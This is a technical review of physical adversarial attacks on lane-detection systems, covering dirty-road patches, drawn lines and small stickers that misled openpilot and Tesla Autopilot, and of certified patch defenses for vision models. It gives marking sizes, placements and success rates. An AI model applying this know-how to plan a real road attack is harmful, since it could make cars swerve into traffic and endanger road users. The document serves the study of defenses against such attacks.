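Cameras on different vehicles view the same flat road from different heights. Mapbox's *Dynamic camera calibration*, which describes software for mapping roads from a vehicle's camera, gives a default height of 1.3 m for apps that do not supply their own. That height would make footprints 7% larger than they are with the reference camera. *Discussion* suggests that an owner with a tape measure will probably measure the height to within about 5%.

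A higher camera makes distant markings look larger but reduces the largest footprint that a small marking reaches. With a truck's camera at an assumed height of 2.44 m, twice the reference height, every marking wholly in view covers twice as many pixels as it does from the car at the same distance. However, the nearest road in the model input is 10.7 m away instead of 5.3 m. Footprints are largest at the bottom edge of the picture, where a small marking covers only a quarter as many pixels for the truck as for the car. These distances and pixel ratios are calculated.

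Lens distortion is a minor correction for the model input. In a common model of a lens that squeezes the outer image inwards, a point at a distance *r* from the centre, in units of the focal length, moves to *r (1 − k r²)*, which scales areas there by *(1 − k r²)(1 − 3k r²)*. With an assumed *k* of 0.1, a small footprint would lose 2% of its pixels at the middle of the model input's bottom edge, 5% in the input's lower corners and 24% in the corners of the full frame (all calculated). The openpilot warp can't undo this distortion, because it keeps straight lines straight and can't straighten bent ones.

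## How much of the image do dirty road patches and small stickers fill?

From 7 m away, the longest dirty road patch in the main experiments fills about 38% of the reference camera's model input and 5% of its full frame. The stickers used in a successful attack on a Tesla were far smaller. A strip 5 m long and half a metre wide, probably larger than those stickers, would fill less than 3% of the model input from the same distance. These percentages are all calculated from published dimensions, assuming a level camera and a flat road. The experiments measured whether the car left its lane, not how much of the image the marking filled.

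### The dirty-road-patch experiments

Sato and colleagues used patches 5.4 m wide and 24 to 36 m long. They take 3.6 m as the standard width of a US highway lane and 2.7 m for a local road, so the patch extends past the lane lines on both sides. They picked 40 ten-second clips from the comma2k19 recordings, half on highways and half on local roads. They attacked each clip twice, once to the left and once to the right, for 80 scenarios.

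An attack counted as a success if the simulated car moved far enough sideways to touch the lane line within 2.5 seconds, a driver reaction time taken from a California handbook. To touch the line, the car must move half the difference between the lane's width and its own, which is 0.735 m on a highway and 0.285 m on a local road.

The success rate was 97.5% for the faintest of three patterns and 100% for the two stronger ones. The patterns differed in brightness but not in size. Even the strongest was on average only about 11% brighter than the original road surface, but a pattern's faintness doesn't affect whether a certified defense can cover it.

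Every pixel of the patch counts toward the footprint, even though the attackers let the pattern occupy only half of the patch's area. The other half is a plain asphalt colour, but it's still part of the attacker's sheet.

These results are for software from 2019. Sato and colleagues also generated new patches for the lane detectors of two older openpilot versions, and the attack succeeded 90% of the time on v0.6.6 and 100% on v0.5.9. Patches made for one version and tried on another succeeded 63% of the time on average. A current openpilot model could respond differently to the same patch.

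None of these tests used a full-size patch on a real road. The researchers had no access to a private test track, and openpilot would not engage in their car below 28 mph. In their trials with a real Toyota Camry, they fed the car a recorded sequence of false lane detections from a simulator, and the car hit cardboard boxes beside the lane in all ten runs. These trials tested how a misled car behaves, so they provide no data on how the patch looks to a camera.

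### Seven metres from the camera or from the bumper?

In the first frame of each scenario, the patch begins 7 m "from the victim". Sato and colleagues do not say there which part of the car they mean, but two of their appendices suggest they measured from the windshield rather than the bumper. In one, a survey of drivers, they describe the patch as 7 m from the driver's eyes one second before the attack succeeds. In the other, a test with a printed patch, they measured from the dashcam and gave 7 m as the distance used when generating the attack.

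The figures below take 7 m as the distance from the camera to the near edge of the patch. If the 7 m were instead measured from the front bumper, and the camera sat 2 m behind it (an assumed figure), the near-edge distance *D* would be 9 m. A 36 m patch would then fill 25% of the model input instead of 38%, and 3.2% of the full frame instead of 5.3% (calculated).

At that distance the patch is too wide for the model input. Its near edge spans 702 columns, but the crop is only 512 columns wide, so the part of the patch closer than 9.6 m runs off both sides (calculated). The full frame is 1164 columns wide and shows the whole patch. The patch's share of the model input is therefore 7.2 times its share of the full frame, instead of the 7.8 times it would be if the crop also showed the whole patch.

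### Patch length and attack success

Sato and colleagues also compared four patch lengths, including two shorter than any in their main experiment. The table lists each patch's success rate and its calculated size, which assumes that the width stayed at 5.4 m.

| Patch length | Road area (calculated) | Share of full frame at 7 m (calculated) | Share of model input at 7 m (calculated) | Success, dirty road patch | Success, single-frame patch |
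|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 m | 65 m² | 4.7% | 34% | 66.25% | 0% |
| 18 m | 97 m² | 5.0% | 36% | 82.5% | 8.75% |
| 24 m | 130 m² | 5.2% | 37% | 90.75% | 21.25% |
| 36 m | 194 m² | 5.3% | 38% | 100% | 50% |

The 90.75% entry in the table can't be exactly right for 80 scenarios, because 72 successes would give 90% and 73 would give 91.25%. It is probably a misprint or comes from a different count. The table also suggests that the success rates of 97.5% and above in the main experiment came from patches at or near 36 m, because a 24 m patch did worse.

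Lengthening the patch from 12 m to 36 m reduces its failures from a third of the scenarios to none, but increases its share of the model input by less than five percentage points. The added 24 m lies between 19 m and 43 m from the camera, where the shallow viewing angle compresses it into 33 pixel rows (calculated).

The difference appears once the car has moved 12 m forward. The far edge of the short patch is then 7 m from the camera, and the part still in view fills 19% of the model input. The long patch still reaches 31 m ahead and fills 57% (both calculated). A long patch can therefore keep misleading the detector after a short one has mostly passed under the car. This matters because openpilot limits steering changes, so the attack needs the detector to misread several frames in a row.

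The last column of the table gives another reason not to infer a patch's success from its size. The footprint limits which pixels an attacker can change, but success also depends on the pattern. The single-frame patch covers the same area of road as the dirty road patch and also aims to bend the detected lane. Its attackers optimized the pattern for one frame under random shifts and rotations, a common method called expectation over transformation, and did not simulate how the car's swerve changes later frames. At 12 m, this patch never succeeded, while the dirty road patch had a 66.25% success rate.

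### The printed patch at 1:12 scale

To test whether a printed pattern still works when filmed by a real camera, Sato and colleagues built a 1:12 model road from sheets of paper and filmed it with the openpilot dashcam on a tripod. The printed patch measured 40 cm by 1 m (calculated) and represented one 4.8 m wide and 12 m long. A miniature patch fills as many pixels as the full-size one if the camera's height and its distance from the patch shrink by the same factor as the patch, because the angles at the lens stay the same.

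The patch made openpilot request a steering angle of 24.5° to the left, close to the 23.4° the attackers designed for. Without the patch, it requested 0.9° to the right. The researchers then moved the camera through 45 positions, at distances equivalent to 5 to 9 m and at nine offsets across the lane. The requested angle stayed between 23.2° and 26.1° to the left.

With the camera in the middle of the lane, the patch would fill about 19% of the model input from 9 m, 31% from 7 m and 50% from 5 m (calculated). Over that range its share more than doubled, but the detector's error hardly changed. The patch's share also had little effect in the driving simulations. Starting the car 1 m closer raises a 36 m patch's share from 38% to 49% (calculated), but it changed the success rate by at most two percentage points at any of the nine lateral positions tested.

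The printed patch was only 12 m long, and patches of that length failed in a third of the simulated scenarios. Its strong effect on individual frames fits the explanation that short patches fail because the car passes them too soon. But this was a single patch made for one scenario, and the researchers checked only the steering request, not a whole drive.

Lighting had a modest effect. The requested angle ranged from 20.2° to 24.5° across 12 lighting conditions, from 15 lux (a very dim scene) to 1,210 lux (an overcast midday). The two weakest results came from the two darkest settings.

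### The 36 m patch from farther away

A patch that dominates the image at 7 m appears as only a thin band near the horizon at 60 m. The table gives the calculated footprint in the image of the patch 5.4 m wide and 36 m long. Because the certificates assume rectangular patches, the last column gives the enclosing rectangle, which is the smallest upright rectangle in the image that contains the whole footprint.

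| Near-edge distance | Rows spanned | Share of full frame | Share of model input | Enclosing rectangle, share of model input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 m | 133 | 5.3% | 38% | 52% |
| 10 m | 87 | 2.6% | 20% | 33% |
| 20 m | 36 | 0.59% | 4.5% | 6.7% |
| 40 m | 13 | 0.12% | 0.94% | 1.2% |
| 60 m | 7 | 0.05% | 0.35% | 0.43% |

The patch's share of the model input grows 56-fold as the car approaches from 60 m to 10 m. The enclosing rectangle is larger than the patch because the patch narrows towards the horizon, leaving the rectangle's top two corners empty. At 60 m, the patch's top and bottom edges differ little in width and the rectangle is only 23% larger than the patch, compared with 64% at 10 m (calculated).

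A patch's length affects its size in the image more when the camera is farther away. A 12 m patch fills 16.5% of the model input from 10 m, 3.2% from 20 m and 0.53% from 40 m. The 36 m patch covers a fifth more pixels than the 12 m patch from 10 m, but nearly 80% more from 40 m. All these figures are calculated.

Sato and colleagues tested the study's longest patch, 5.4 m wide and 70 m long, in the driving simulator LGSVL, which they connected to openpilot v0.6.6. The car started 50 m or 100 m before the patch, at nine positions across the lane, and the attack succeeded from all 18 starting points. The car hit a concrete barrier in the highway scene and an oncoming truck in the local-road scene.

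If the simulated camera matched the reference camera, this patch would fill 0.69% of the model input from 50 m and 0.14% from 100 m. At 7 m it would fill 39%, only slightly more than the 36 m patch (all figures calculated). The car first steered correctly towards the centre of its lane, then began to veer.

### A patch in separate pieces

A single sheet 36 m long is hard to lay on a public road unnoticed. Sato and colleagues therefore tried smaller sheets, each 1.8 m wide and 7.2 m long. They estimate from product videos that two people could lay one in 5 to 10 seconds. Fifteen of these sheets, three across and five along, would cover the full patch. The program that designs the attack keeps only the positions where the pattern is strongest and leaves the rest of the road bare.

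| Pieces | Road area (calculated) | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 194 m² | 100% |
| 12 | 156 m² | 98.8% |
| 8 | 104 m² | 93.8% |
| 6 | 78 m² | 76.3% |

Across the two experiments, success rose with the area of road covered, with one exception. Eight pieces did slightly better than an unbroken 24 m patch, even though they cover a fifth less road. Six pieces did better than an unbroken 12 m patch, but they cover a fifth more road. Share of the image in the first frame predicts success less well than area does, because a piece that starts small and distant will be close to the camera a second or two later.

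How much of the model input eight pieces fill depends strongly on which eight they are. From 7 m, a mid-lane piece in the nearest row covers 14,047 px, or 10.7% of the model input. A piece in the farthest row, 35.8 m from the camera, covers 218 px, or 0.17%. The eight largest footprints would total 36% of the model input and the eight smallest 2.8% (all calculated). The share for real selections will fall between these limits and vary by scenario.

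A certificate for a single rectangle would have to enclose all the pieces, along with the bare road between them.

### Lines drawn on the road

Sato and colleagues tested whether the attack needs so much area. They replaced the patch with a solid white line 10 cm wide, the typical width of a lane marking, drawn straight from the near edge of the patch area to the far edge. They marked points every 20 cm along both edges, tried every line joining a near point to a far one, and kept the best result for each scenario.

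When the area was 12 m long, the line succeeded in two of 80 scenarios (2.5%), even though it was the best of several hundred (calculated) that the search had examined. The success rate rose to 13.75% at 18 m, 31.25% at 24 m and 53.75% at 36 m.

For lines, too, length mattered much more than the number of pixels. From 7 m, a 36 m line covers 1,004 px, which is 0.10% of the full frame, 0.77% of the model input and about 2% of what the 36 m patch covers (all calculated). It still achieved more than half of that patch's success rate. A 12 m line also covers about 2% of the pixels of a patch of the same length, but it achieved less than a twentieth of that patch's success rate.

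The size of the rectangle needed to enclose a line depends on the line's direction. A line running straight ahead of the camera fits in a rectangle that fills 0.17% of the full frame. A line crossing the patch area diagonally, from the near left corner to the far right, needs a rectangle that fills 5.3%, as much as the footprint of the whole patch. Both percentages are calculated.

### The stickers that misled a Tesla

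The drawn line was meant as a stronger version of an earlier attack on a commercial system. *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (Tencent Keen Security Lab, 2019) reports that stickers on the road made a Tesla's Autopilot steer into the oncoming lane. According to the lab, the attack needed no access to the car's computers while it took place, although the researchers had studied the software beforehand.

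In *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot*, the researchers first added three tiny squares to an image from the car's camera, and the software recognized a lane there with high confidence. They then turned to markings on the ground.

Tesla did not dispute the result but rejected its importance. It wrote, in a reply that Tencent Keen Security Lab published, that drivers can override Autopilot at any time with the steering wheel or brakes and should always be ready to do so. FreightWaves' *Researchers trick Tesla Autopilot using stickers on the road* cites experts who considered the demonstration a legitimate safety concern but outside the accepted scope of attacks on autonomous vehicles.

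The lab's summary gives no dimensions for the stickers. Sato and colleagues say the marking is under 5 m long but don't give its width. For a cautious upper estimate, we can assume that all the stickers fit within a strip 5 m long and 0.5 m wide. From 7 m, this strip, if directly ahead of the camera, covers 3,400 px, or 2.6% of the model input. The rectangle enclosing it covers 0.42% of the full frame and 3.3% of the model input (all calculated).

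Moving the strip sideways enlarges its enclosing rectangle but not its footprint, because the strip slants towards the horizon. If its centreline is 1.8 m to the side, where a highway lane line would be, the rectangle grows to 0.97% of the full frame and 7.0% of the model input (calculated). The position of a small marking can therefore matter as much as doubling its width.

### Stickers one centimetre wide

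*Too Good to Be Safe* (2021), a later paper by Jing, Tang and colleagues, including several members of the Tencent lab, has better measurements. They studied the lane detector of a Tesla Model S with the 2018.6.1 software. They located the camera image and the detector's output in the memory of the car's graphics processor, so they could edit the image, run the detector on it and see at once whether it detected a lane.

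Their search is for markings that a driver would overlook. It describes each marking by its size and position on the road in centimetres, then projects it into the image with the pinhole equations after correcting for lens distortion. A marking's score is the strength of the false lane divided by the marking's visibility, which is the number of pixels changed times their increase in brightness. The score therefore favours small markings, and a small marking can score higher than a larger one without producing a stronger false lane.

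For five scenes, the best markings were 1 to 5 cm wide, 59 to 133 cm long and 10 to 15 m from the camera. They raised the brightness of the road by only 7 to 28 steps on a scale of 255. The average marking, 2 cm by 93 cm, 12.6 m away and about 2 m to the side, would cover 8 px in the reference camera's model input. Its enclosing rectangle would cover about 70 px, or 0.05% of the input (calculated).

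Jing and colleagues then put white stickers on a real road in two arrangements. The first was a single sticker 1 cm wide and 1.5 m long. The second was two stickers, each 1 cm wide and 0.4 m long, set 0.7 m apart. The team drove towards the stickers from 15 m away to 3 m away and recorded the detector's output in 60 frames.

The single sticker could produce a false lane over this whole range, most clearly between 5 m and 12 m. The pair worked best between 5 m and 7 m. Stickers parallel to the direction of travel worked better than stickers turned by 15° or 30°, and darkness did not weaken the effect.

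A sticker 1 cm wide is only 0.6 pixels across in the reference camera's image from 15 m away. The whole 1.5 m sticker covers about 4 pixels from that distance and 33 pixels, or 0.025% of the model input, from 7 m (all calculated). Its share of a Tesla's camera image would differ somewhat. Jing and colleagues report that the Tesla's image is 1280 × 960 pixels and that lane detection uses only the main one of three front cameras, but they do not give the focal length. The detector responded to the sticker even though no plausible correction for the camera would bring it close to 1% of the image.

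Jing and colleagues tested the effect on steering by placing stickers at a crossroads, where the painted lines stop. The car, driving itself at about 40 km/h, detected the stickers as the left edge of its lane, followed them 5.1 m sideways and continued in the lane for oncoming traffic. They give no sticker sizes for this drive, so the 1 cm sticker from the detection test may not have been enough to cause this.

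The figures below are the calculated share of the reference camera's model input that each smaller marking fills when wholly in view.

| Marking | 7 m | 10 m | 20 m | 40 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One patch piece, 1.8 m × 7.2 m | 10.7% | 4.6% | 0.80% | 0.12% |
| Assumed sticker strip, 0.5 m × 5 m | 2.6% | 1.1% | 0.17% | 0.025% |
| Drawn line, 10 cm × 36 m | 0.77% | 0.37% | 0.08% | 0.017% |
| Sticker, 1 cm × 1.5 m | 0.025% | 0.009% | 0.001% | 0.0002% |

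Existing lane lines help explain why a 1 cm sticker can create a lane for Tesla's detector when a line 10 cm wide and 12 m long barely disturbed openpilot. Tesla's detector had found no line before the stickers were added, whereas the lines added in the openpilot tests competed with real lane lines still visible on both sides. Sato and colleagues conclude that markings may need to cover a larger area on roads with lane lines, but their evidence comes from one detector.

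### Other lane detectors

Other detectors were easier to mislead with a line. In *On Robustness of Lane Detection Models to Physical-World Adversarial Attacks*, Sato and Chen (2021) tested the patch and the drawn line on four published detectors with different designs. SCNN labels every pixel as lane line or background. UltraFast picks one position for each lane line in each image row. LaneATT starts from a set of straight candidate lines and shifts them, and PolyLaneNet fits a curve, as openpilot does.

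The set-up followed the openpilot study, with a 5.4 m by 36 m patch that began 7 m from the car. The tests used 20 highway clips from comma2k19, attacked in both directions, and openpilot's steering software turned the detected lines into a path. A search program chose the start, end and width of the drawn line, so the line's footprint varied between scenarios.

| Detector | Success, dirty road patch | Success, drawn line | Off course without an attack |
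|---|---|---|---|
| LaneATT | 98% | 95% | 20% |
| SCNN | 98% | 70% | 30% |
| UltraFast | 90% | 93% | 25% |
| PolyLaneNet | 78% | 48% | 5% |

An attack counts as a success if it moves the car more than 0.735 m to either side of its path on the same drive without the marking. The last column shows that even with no attack, the simulated car strayed more than 0.735 m from the human driver's path in 5% to 30% of drives. Sato and Chen attribute such cases to several causes, including errors in the motion model and drivers who did not keep to the centre.

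If only deviations in the intended direction count, the line outperformed the patch against LaneATT (90% to 78%) and UltraFast (83% to 75%). The attackers had full knowledge of the detector when they made the patch, but used only its output to search for a line. Against these two detectors, a marking with a small fraction of the patch's area is therefore at least as dangerous, and the attacker needs to know less about the detector.

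PolyLaneNet's low figure for the drawn line, 48%, partly reflects the limits of the attacker's search method. Lines that the search found for LaneATT misled PolyLaneNet in 90% of scenarios, so the search had evidently missed effective lines when it targeted PolyLaneNet itself.

Sato and Chen also tried a narrower patch, 3.6 m wide and 36 m long, on still images from the TuSimple collection. It lowered the accuracy of LaneATT's detected lines from 94% to 51% and that of SCNN's from 89% to 58%. From 7 m away, a patch this size would fill 3.6% of the reference camera's full frame and 28% of the model input (calculated). These shares don't apply to the four detectors' inputs, because the TuSimple images came from different cameras and were cropped differently.

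SCNN, which labels each pixel, is the closest match to the certified defenses among the four detectors. According to Sato and Chen, reverse engineering indicates that the Tesla Model S also used a detector of this type. A certificate for such a detector would therefore have to cover markings that range in size from a few pixels to more than a third of the image.

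## How large a patch can certified defenses cover?

Published certificates usually cover patches that take up 0.4% to 3% of the image. For segmentation, Yatsura and colleagues use a budget of 1% for certified detection and 0.5% for certified recovery. They also tested detection with patches of up to 5% and recovery with patches of up to 2%. Even within the budget, the guarantee holds at only some pixels, and it covers small objects much less often than large surfaces.

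### Demasked Smoothing

Yatsura and colleagues call their method Demasked Smoothing. It works with any segmentation model, without retraining, and processes an image in four steps:

1. The software makes several copies of the image and blanks out a different part of each copy, usually in vertical bands.
2. An inpainting model, which is a network trained to fill in missing parts of pictures, repaints the blank areas from what is still visible.
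3. The segmentation model assigns a class to every pixel of each repainted copy.
4. The software compares the copies pixel by pixel.

Repainting is necessary because a segmentation model has to classify every pixel, including the hidden ones, and tends to treat a solid black band as an object in the scene. In a test on 200 images with a model called Swin, detection certified 62.89% of pixels with repainting and 21.19% with plain black bands. If the mask hides the whole patch, repainting can't bring the attack back, because the inpainting model receives nothing that the attacker controls.

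### Why the detection guarantee holds

For detection, the bands are at least as wide as the patch and overlap enough that one of them hides it completely, wherever it is. If the bands are *w* pixels wide and the patch is *p* pixels wide, each band starts *w − p + 1* pixels after the previous one. A patch that extends past the right edge of one band then starts at or after the left edge of the next, so that band or a later one hides it.

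Twenty bands, each 60 px wide and starting 25 px apart, would hide a 36 px square patch, the size for a 1% budget, anywhere in the reference camera's model input (calculated). Each band runs from top to bottom, so it hides a patch of any height. The direction of the bands therefore matters for long or wide road markings.

The defense outputs the ordinary segmentation of the unmasked image. It raises an alert at every pixel whose class differs in the segmentation of at least one repainted copy.

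This catches an attack because one of the bands hides the patch. With that band in place, the attacked and clean images are identical, so their repainted copies have the same class at every pixel. If a pixel has no alert on either image, its output on each image matches that class, so the two outputs are equal, as certified detection requires.

### Why the recovery guarantee holds

Recovery hides far more of the image. The software divides the picture into columns as wide as the patch and makes five copies, each showing every fifth column and hiding the rest. A patch can overlap at most two neighbouring columns, and each column is visible in only one copy, so the patch can affect at most two copies. The software predicts each pixel's class from each copy and takes a majority vote. If all five predictions for a pixel agree on the clean image, at least three stay the same after an attack, so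 the majority class does not change.

In general, let *K* be the number of copies and *T* the largest number that one patch can affect. The guarantee requires

*K ≥ 2T + 1*, with all *K* votes in agreement.

At least *K − T* votes then survive the attack, which is at least *T + 1* and therefore more than the attacker controls. With five copies, a single dissenting vote on the clean image voids the guarantee, because the attacker could turn a four-to-one majority into a two-to-three defeat.

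A square patch covering 0.5% of the image is about 26 px wide in the model input, which would be divided into 20 columns. Each copy would show four columns, and the inpainting model would have to reconstruct the other 80% of the image (calculated). Yatsura and colleagues also tried rows and two patterns of scattered blocks. The block patterns need more copies because a patch can affect up to four blocks at once. They need seven copies if the patch can affect three blocks, and nine if it can affect four.

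### How many pixels the guarantees cover

The main tests used a segmentation model called BEiT-B and ADE20K, a general collection of indoor and outdoor scenes with 150 classes. The figures below are measured on ADE20K's 2,000 validation images.

| | Detection, 1% patch, columns | Detection, 1% patch, rows | Recovery, 0.5% patch, columns | Recovery, 0.5% patch, rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels certified and correct | 63.55% | 58.34% | 46.22% | 31.71% |
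| Mean intersection over union, no attack | 53.08 | 53.08 | 24.92 | 16.33 |
| Certified recall, large classes | 57.33% | 50.05% | 41.26% | 16.72% |
| Certified recall, all classes | 32.55% | 26.65% | 12.98% | 4.83% |
| False alert ratio | 20.04% | 25.24% | – | – |

Intersection over union measures how well the predicted area of a class matches its true area. It divides the number of pixels in both areas by the number in at least one of them. The table gives the average over all classes as a percentage. Detection does not change the model's output, so the score stays at 53.08. Recovery replaces the output with a vote across the five repainted copies, which cuts the score by more than half even without an attack.

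Columns did better than rows in both modes. Yatsura and colleagues say this is because most of the pictures have a clear horizon, so a visible column contains a slice of nearly everything in the background. The scattered blocks scored between columns and rows, with 38.64% of pixels certified for seven copies and 34.36% for nine.

The false alert ratio is meant to be a share of correctly classified pixels, but the figures that Yatsura and colleagues report fit a share of all pixels better. The certified correct pixels and the false alerts add up to 83.59% with column masks and 83.58% with row masks. If both figures are shares of all pixels, each sum should equal the share that BEiT-B classifies correctly, which doesn't depend on the masks. If this reading is right, false alerts affect 24% of correctly classified pixels with columns and 30% with rows (calculated).

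Recall is the share of a class's true pixels that the model finds, and certified recall counts only those with a guarantee. For detection with columns, BEiT-B finds 70.92% of the pixels of large classes, and most of these are certified. Averaged over all classes, it finds 64.45%, of which only about half are certified. A class counts as large if it fills on average more than 20% of the images in which it appears. Yatsura and colleagues mention road as an example, but it is not in their list of the 19 large ADE20K classes, which includes wall, building, sky and runway. The large-class figures are therefore at best an indirect guide to road surfaces.

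The share of certified pixels can be fairly high even when the segmentation is useless. Yatsura and colleagues adapted an older classifier defense, Derandomized Smoothing, to segmentation by showing the model one narrow column of the image at a time and blacking out the rest. In most images, the model labelled the blacked-out area as wall. Because walls are so common in ADE20K, 28.01% of pixels were still certified and correct, although the mean intersection over union was only 0.42%.

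Other models gave similar results, but certified shares were lower on a second dataset. With columns, the certified share for detecting a 1% patch on ADE20K ranged from 60.57% for PSPNet, an older convolutional network, to 65.44% for BEiT-L, a larger version of BEiT-B. On COCO-Stuff-10K, which has 171 classes, PSPNet reached 47.09% for detection and 29.51% for recovery of a 0.5% patch.

### Larger patches, resolution and speed

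Yatsura and colleagues tested different patch sizes on 200 ADE20K images and report that detection results remain high even for a patch of 5%, while recovery results decline slowly up to 2%. They warn that recovery against large patches may not be good enough for practical use unless robustness matters more than accuracy on clean images. There is therefore no sharp size limit, but the guarantees weaken as patches grow. A wider patch requires wider bands, which leave the inpainting model less to work from, so the copies disagree at more pixels.

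The images were probably about 500 px across. This figure is calculated from the comparison with Derandomized Smoothing, for which Yatsura and colleagues widened its columns in proportion to the images, from 19 px for 224 px images to 42 px. The openpilot model input is similar in width, at 512 px, but only 256 px high. A patch's size as a percentage also does not determine its shape, and the band calculations for the model input assume a square patch.

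Speed is a separate obstacle. Certifying the 2,000 ADE20K images on five data-centre graphics processors took about 1.2 hours for recovery and 2 hours for detection. That is 2.2 and 3.6 seconds per image (calculated), while openpilot processes a frame every 0.05 seconds. The copies don't depend on each other, so enough hardware could process them all at once. Repainting takes about as long as segmentation, so the delay would then be roughly twice that of the segmentation model alone (calculated).

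### Frames that already contain the marking

Both guarantees start from a clean frame, but a car approaching an adversarial marking receives only the attacked one. The recovery guarantee can still apply. If one patch turns the clean frame into the attacked frame, a patch of the same size showing the original road turns it back. So if all five copies of the attacked frame agree at a pixel, the guarantee also covers the clean frame, and the output there is what the clean frame would have produced.

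The attacker can still try to make the copies disagree, so that the car gets an output but no certificate. To guarantee in advance that attacked frames will also be certified, the defense must withstand two patches at once, the attacker's and a hypothetical one that restores the road. For *N* patches the condition is *K ≥ 2NT + 1*, so for two patches column masks need nine copies instead of five.

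Yatsura and colleagues tested this stronger guarantee only for a patch covering 0.1% of the image, which would be a square of about 11 px in the model input (calculated). The guarantee held for 41.96% of pixels on ADE20K.

Detection has no equivalent check because its guarantee applies only at pixels that would have no alert on the clean frame, and the car can't identify those pixels. An attacker could, in principle, change the class and suppress the alert at a pixel where the clean frame would have raised a false alert.

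### Certificates for image classifiers

Most certified patch defenses protect image classifiers, which give one label to a whole picture. Researchers usually test them on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, at 224 × 224 px. At that size, a patch covering 2% of the image is a square of 32 × 32 px. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the model labels correctly and that also have a guarantee.

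PatchCleanser, published in 2022, set the standard for several years. It can protect any classifier and uses two rounds of masking, which Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) explain in *MRCert*. The first round hides one part of the image at a time, with masks arranged so that at least one hides the whole patch. If a masked version gets a different label from the unmasked image, PatchCleanser adds each possible second mask to that version in turn. It returns the new label if none of the second masks changes it, and otherwise keeps the original label.

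PatchCleanser certifies an image if the classifier labels it correctly under every pair of masks. After an attack, the masked version whose first mask hides the patch keeps the correct label under every second mask, so it passes the test. A masked version with a wrong label fails because one of the second masks hides the patch and restores the correct label. For a square patch covering 2% of an ImageNet image, at any position, *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) reports that PatchCleanser has a certified accuracy of 62.1% and an accuracy of 83.9% on clean images.

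Testing pairs of masks is slow, because doubling the number of masks roughly quadruples the number of masked copies the classifier may have to process. *CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) proposes a single round of masking in which each possible patch position is hidden by a fixed number of masks, six in the main tests. It reports certified accuracies of 77.6%, 75.5% and 74.0% for patches of 1%, 2% and 3% on ImageNet, compared with 66.4%, 62.1% and 59.0% for PatchCleanser. By its formula, covering every position of a 2% patch six times takes 1,176 masked copies of each picture (calculated).

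However, CertMask's voting rule appears to leave a gap. If the copies disagree, the method returns the label that occurs exactly six times, or the majority label if no label does. If a patch misleads all but one of the copies in which it is visible, the correct label occurs seven times instead of six, so the method could return the wrong majority label. Such a patch may be hard to find, but a certificate has to rule it out. CertMask's figures are therefore best treated as claims until someone resolves this point.

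#### Detection with HiCert

Detection is easier for classifiers too. In the basic version, an image is certified if every masked copy gets the correct label, and the defense warns whenever a copy's label differs from the unmasked image's. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) extends this to images where some masked copies get a wrong label. Its method, HiCert, certifies such an image if the classifier's confidence in each wrong label is below a threshold. In return, it also warns about any input if the classifier's confidence on a masked copy is below that threshold.

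The guarantee again depends on the mask that hides the patch. With that mask applied, the clean and attacked images are identical, so they get the same label. If that label is correct, it differs from the attacker's wrong label and triggers a warning. If it is wrong, its confidence is low, which also triggers a warning.

For a 2% patch on ImageNet, HiCert with a threshold of 0.8 raises certified accuracy from the basic method's 69.3% to 82.0%, close to the classifier's clean accuracy of 82.5%. However, it also raises the share of correctly labelled clean images that trigger a warning from 16.0% to 48.6%. At a threshold of 0.5, HiCert certifies 77.9% and gives false warnings on 25.6%. A detection certificate means little without its false warning rate, because a threshold of 1 would certify everything by warning about everything.

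Images without a certificate are often vulnerable in practice. When Zhou and colleagues ran a real patch attack against the basic method on ImageNet, the attack succeeded on more than a quarter of the images at every patch size they tried.

The detection results also support the doubt about CertMask. ViP, an earlier detection method, certifies 74.6% of ImageNet pictures against a 2% patch, close to the 75.5% that Lyu and colleagues report for recovery. The two figures should be close if one round of masking can support detection but not recovery, which is the stronger guarantee.

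#### Recovery with MRCert

Inputs that already contain a patch are a problem for classifiers as well as segmentation models. Zhou and colleagues prove that PatchCleanser's test never certifies an attacked image whose patch has changed the classifier's label, even if PatchCleanser recovers the correct label. Their method, MRCert, uses up to four masks at a time and can certify some of these images.

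Using more masks makes the certificate harder to obtain. For clean images with a 2% patch budget, MRCert's certified accuracy is 39.5%, compared with 53.4% for PatchCURE, a more efficient method from the same family as PatchCleanser. If the certificate must also hold for every patched version of the image, the figure falls to 15.6%. Zhou and colleagues also report that neither PatchCURE nor a leading voting-based method certified any image against two patches of 48 × 48 px or more. A 48 × 48 px patch covers 4.6% of the image (calculated).

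The table compares the methods by patch size. All figures are measured certified accuracies on ImageNet, but they come from different classifiers, so small differences between rows mean little.

| Method | Guarantee | 0.5% patch | 1% patch | 2% patch | 3% patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCleanser | Recovery | – | 66.4% | 62.1% | 59.0% |
| CertMask | Recovery (disputable) | – | 77.6% | 75.5% | 74.0% |
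| PatchCURE | Recovery | 63.5% | – | 53.4% | – |
| MRCert | Recovery | 57.8% | – | 39.5% | – |
| MRCert, including all patched versions | Recovery | 38.7% | – | 15.6% | – |
| Basic masking | Detection | 71.7% | – | 69.3% | – |
| HiCert, threshold 0.8 | Detection | 82.1% | – | 82.0% | – |

Some defenses cover much larger patches but give a weaker guarantee. The method in *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) guarantees only that the correct label stays among the classifier's top *k* labels. It certifies up to 57.3% of images against a 96 px patch, which is 18% of the picture (calculated). A list of likely labels is useful for a shopping app that shows several products, but it isn't enough for a car, which has to steer by one set of lane lines.

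### Why thin lane markings are harder than whole-image labels

A classifier needs to give only one answer per image, and it can still identify the main object when a large part of the image is missing. A segmentation model has to label every pixel, including those the patch covers, and Yatsura and colleagues point out that a patch can cover a small object completely.

In that case, no recovery method can give a correct certified answer for every scene. Take two clean pictures of the same road that are identical except for one spot, which has a dash of lane paint in one picture and bare asphalt in the other. If the same patch covers that spot in both, the attacked pictures are identical, so any model gives them the same output. A recovery certificate for those pixels would require the output for each clean picture to match the output for its attacked version. The model would then have to label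 the spot as paint in both clean pictures or asphalt in both, and would be wrong about one of them.

Detection faces a similar limit. An attacker could use the patch to make a road with a dash look exactly like a bare road. The defense would have to raise an alert on that picture, even though an unattacked bare road would produce the same one. It therefore cannot give a correct, certified and alert-free answer for both clean scenes.

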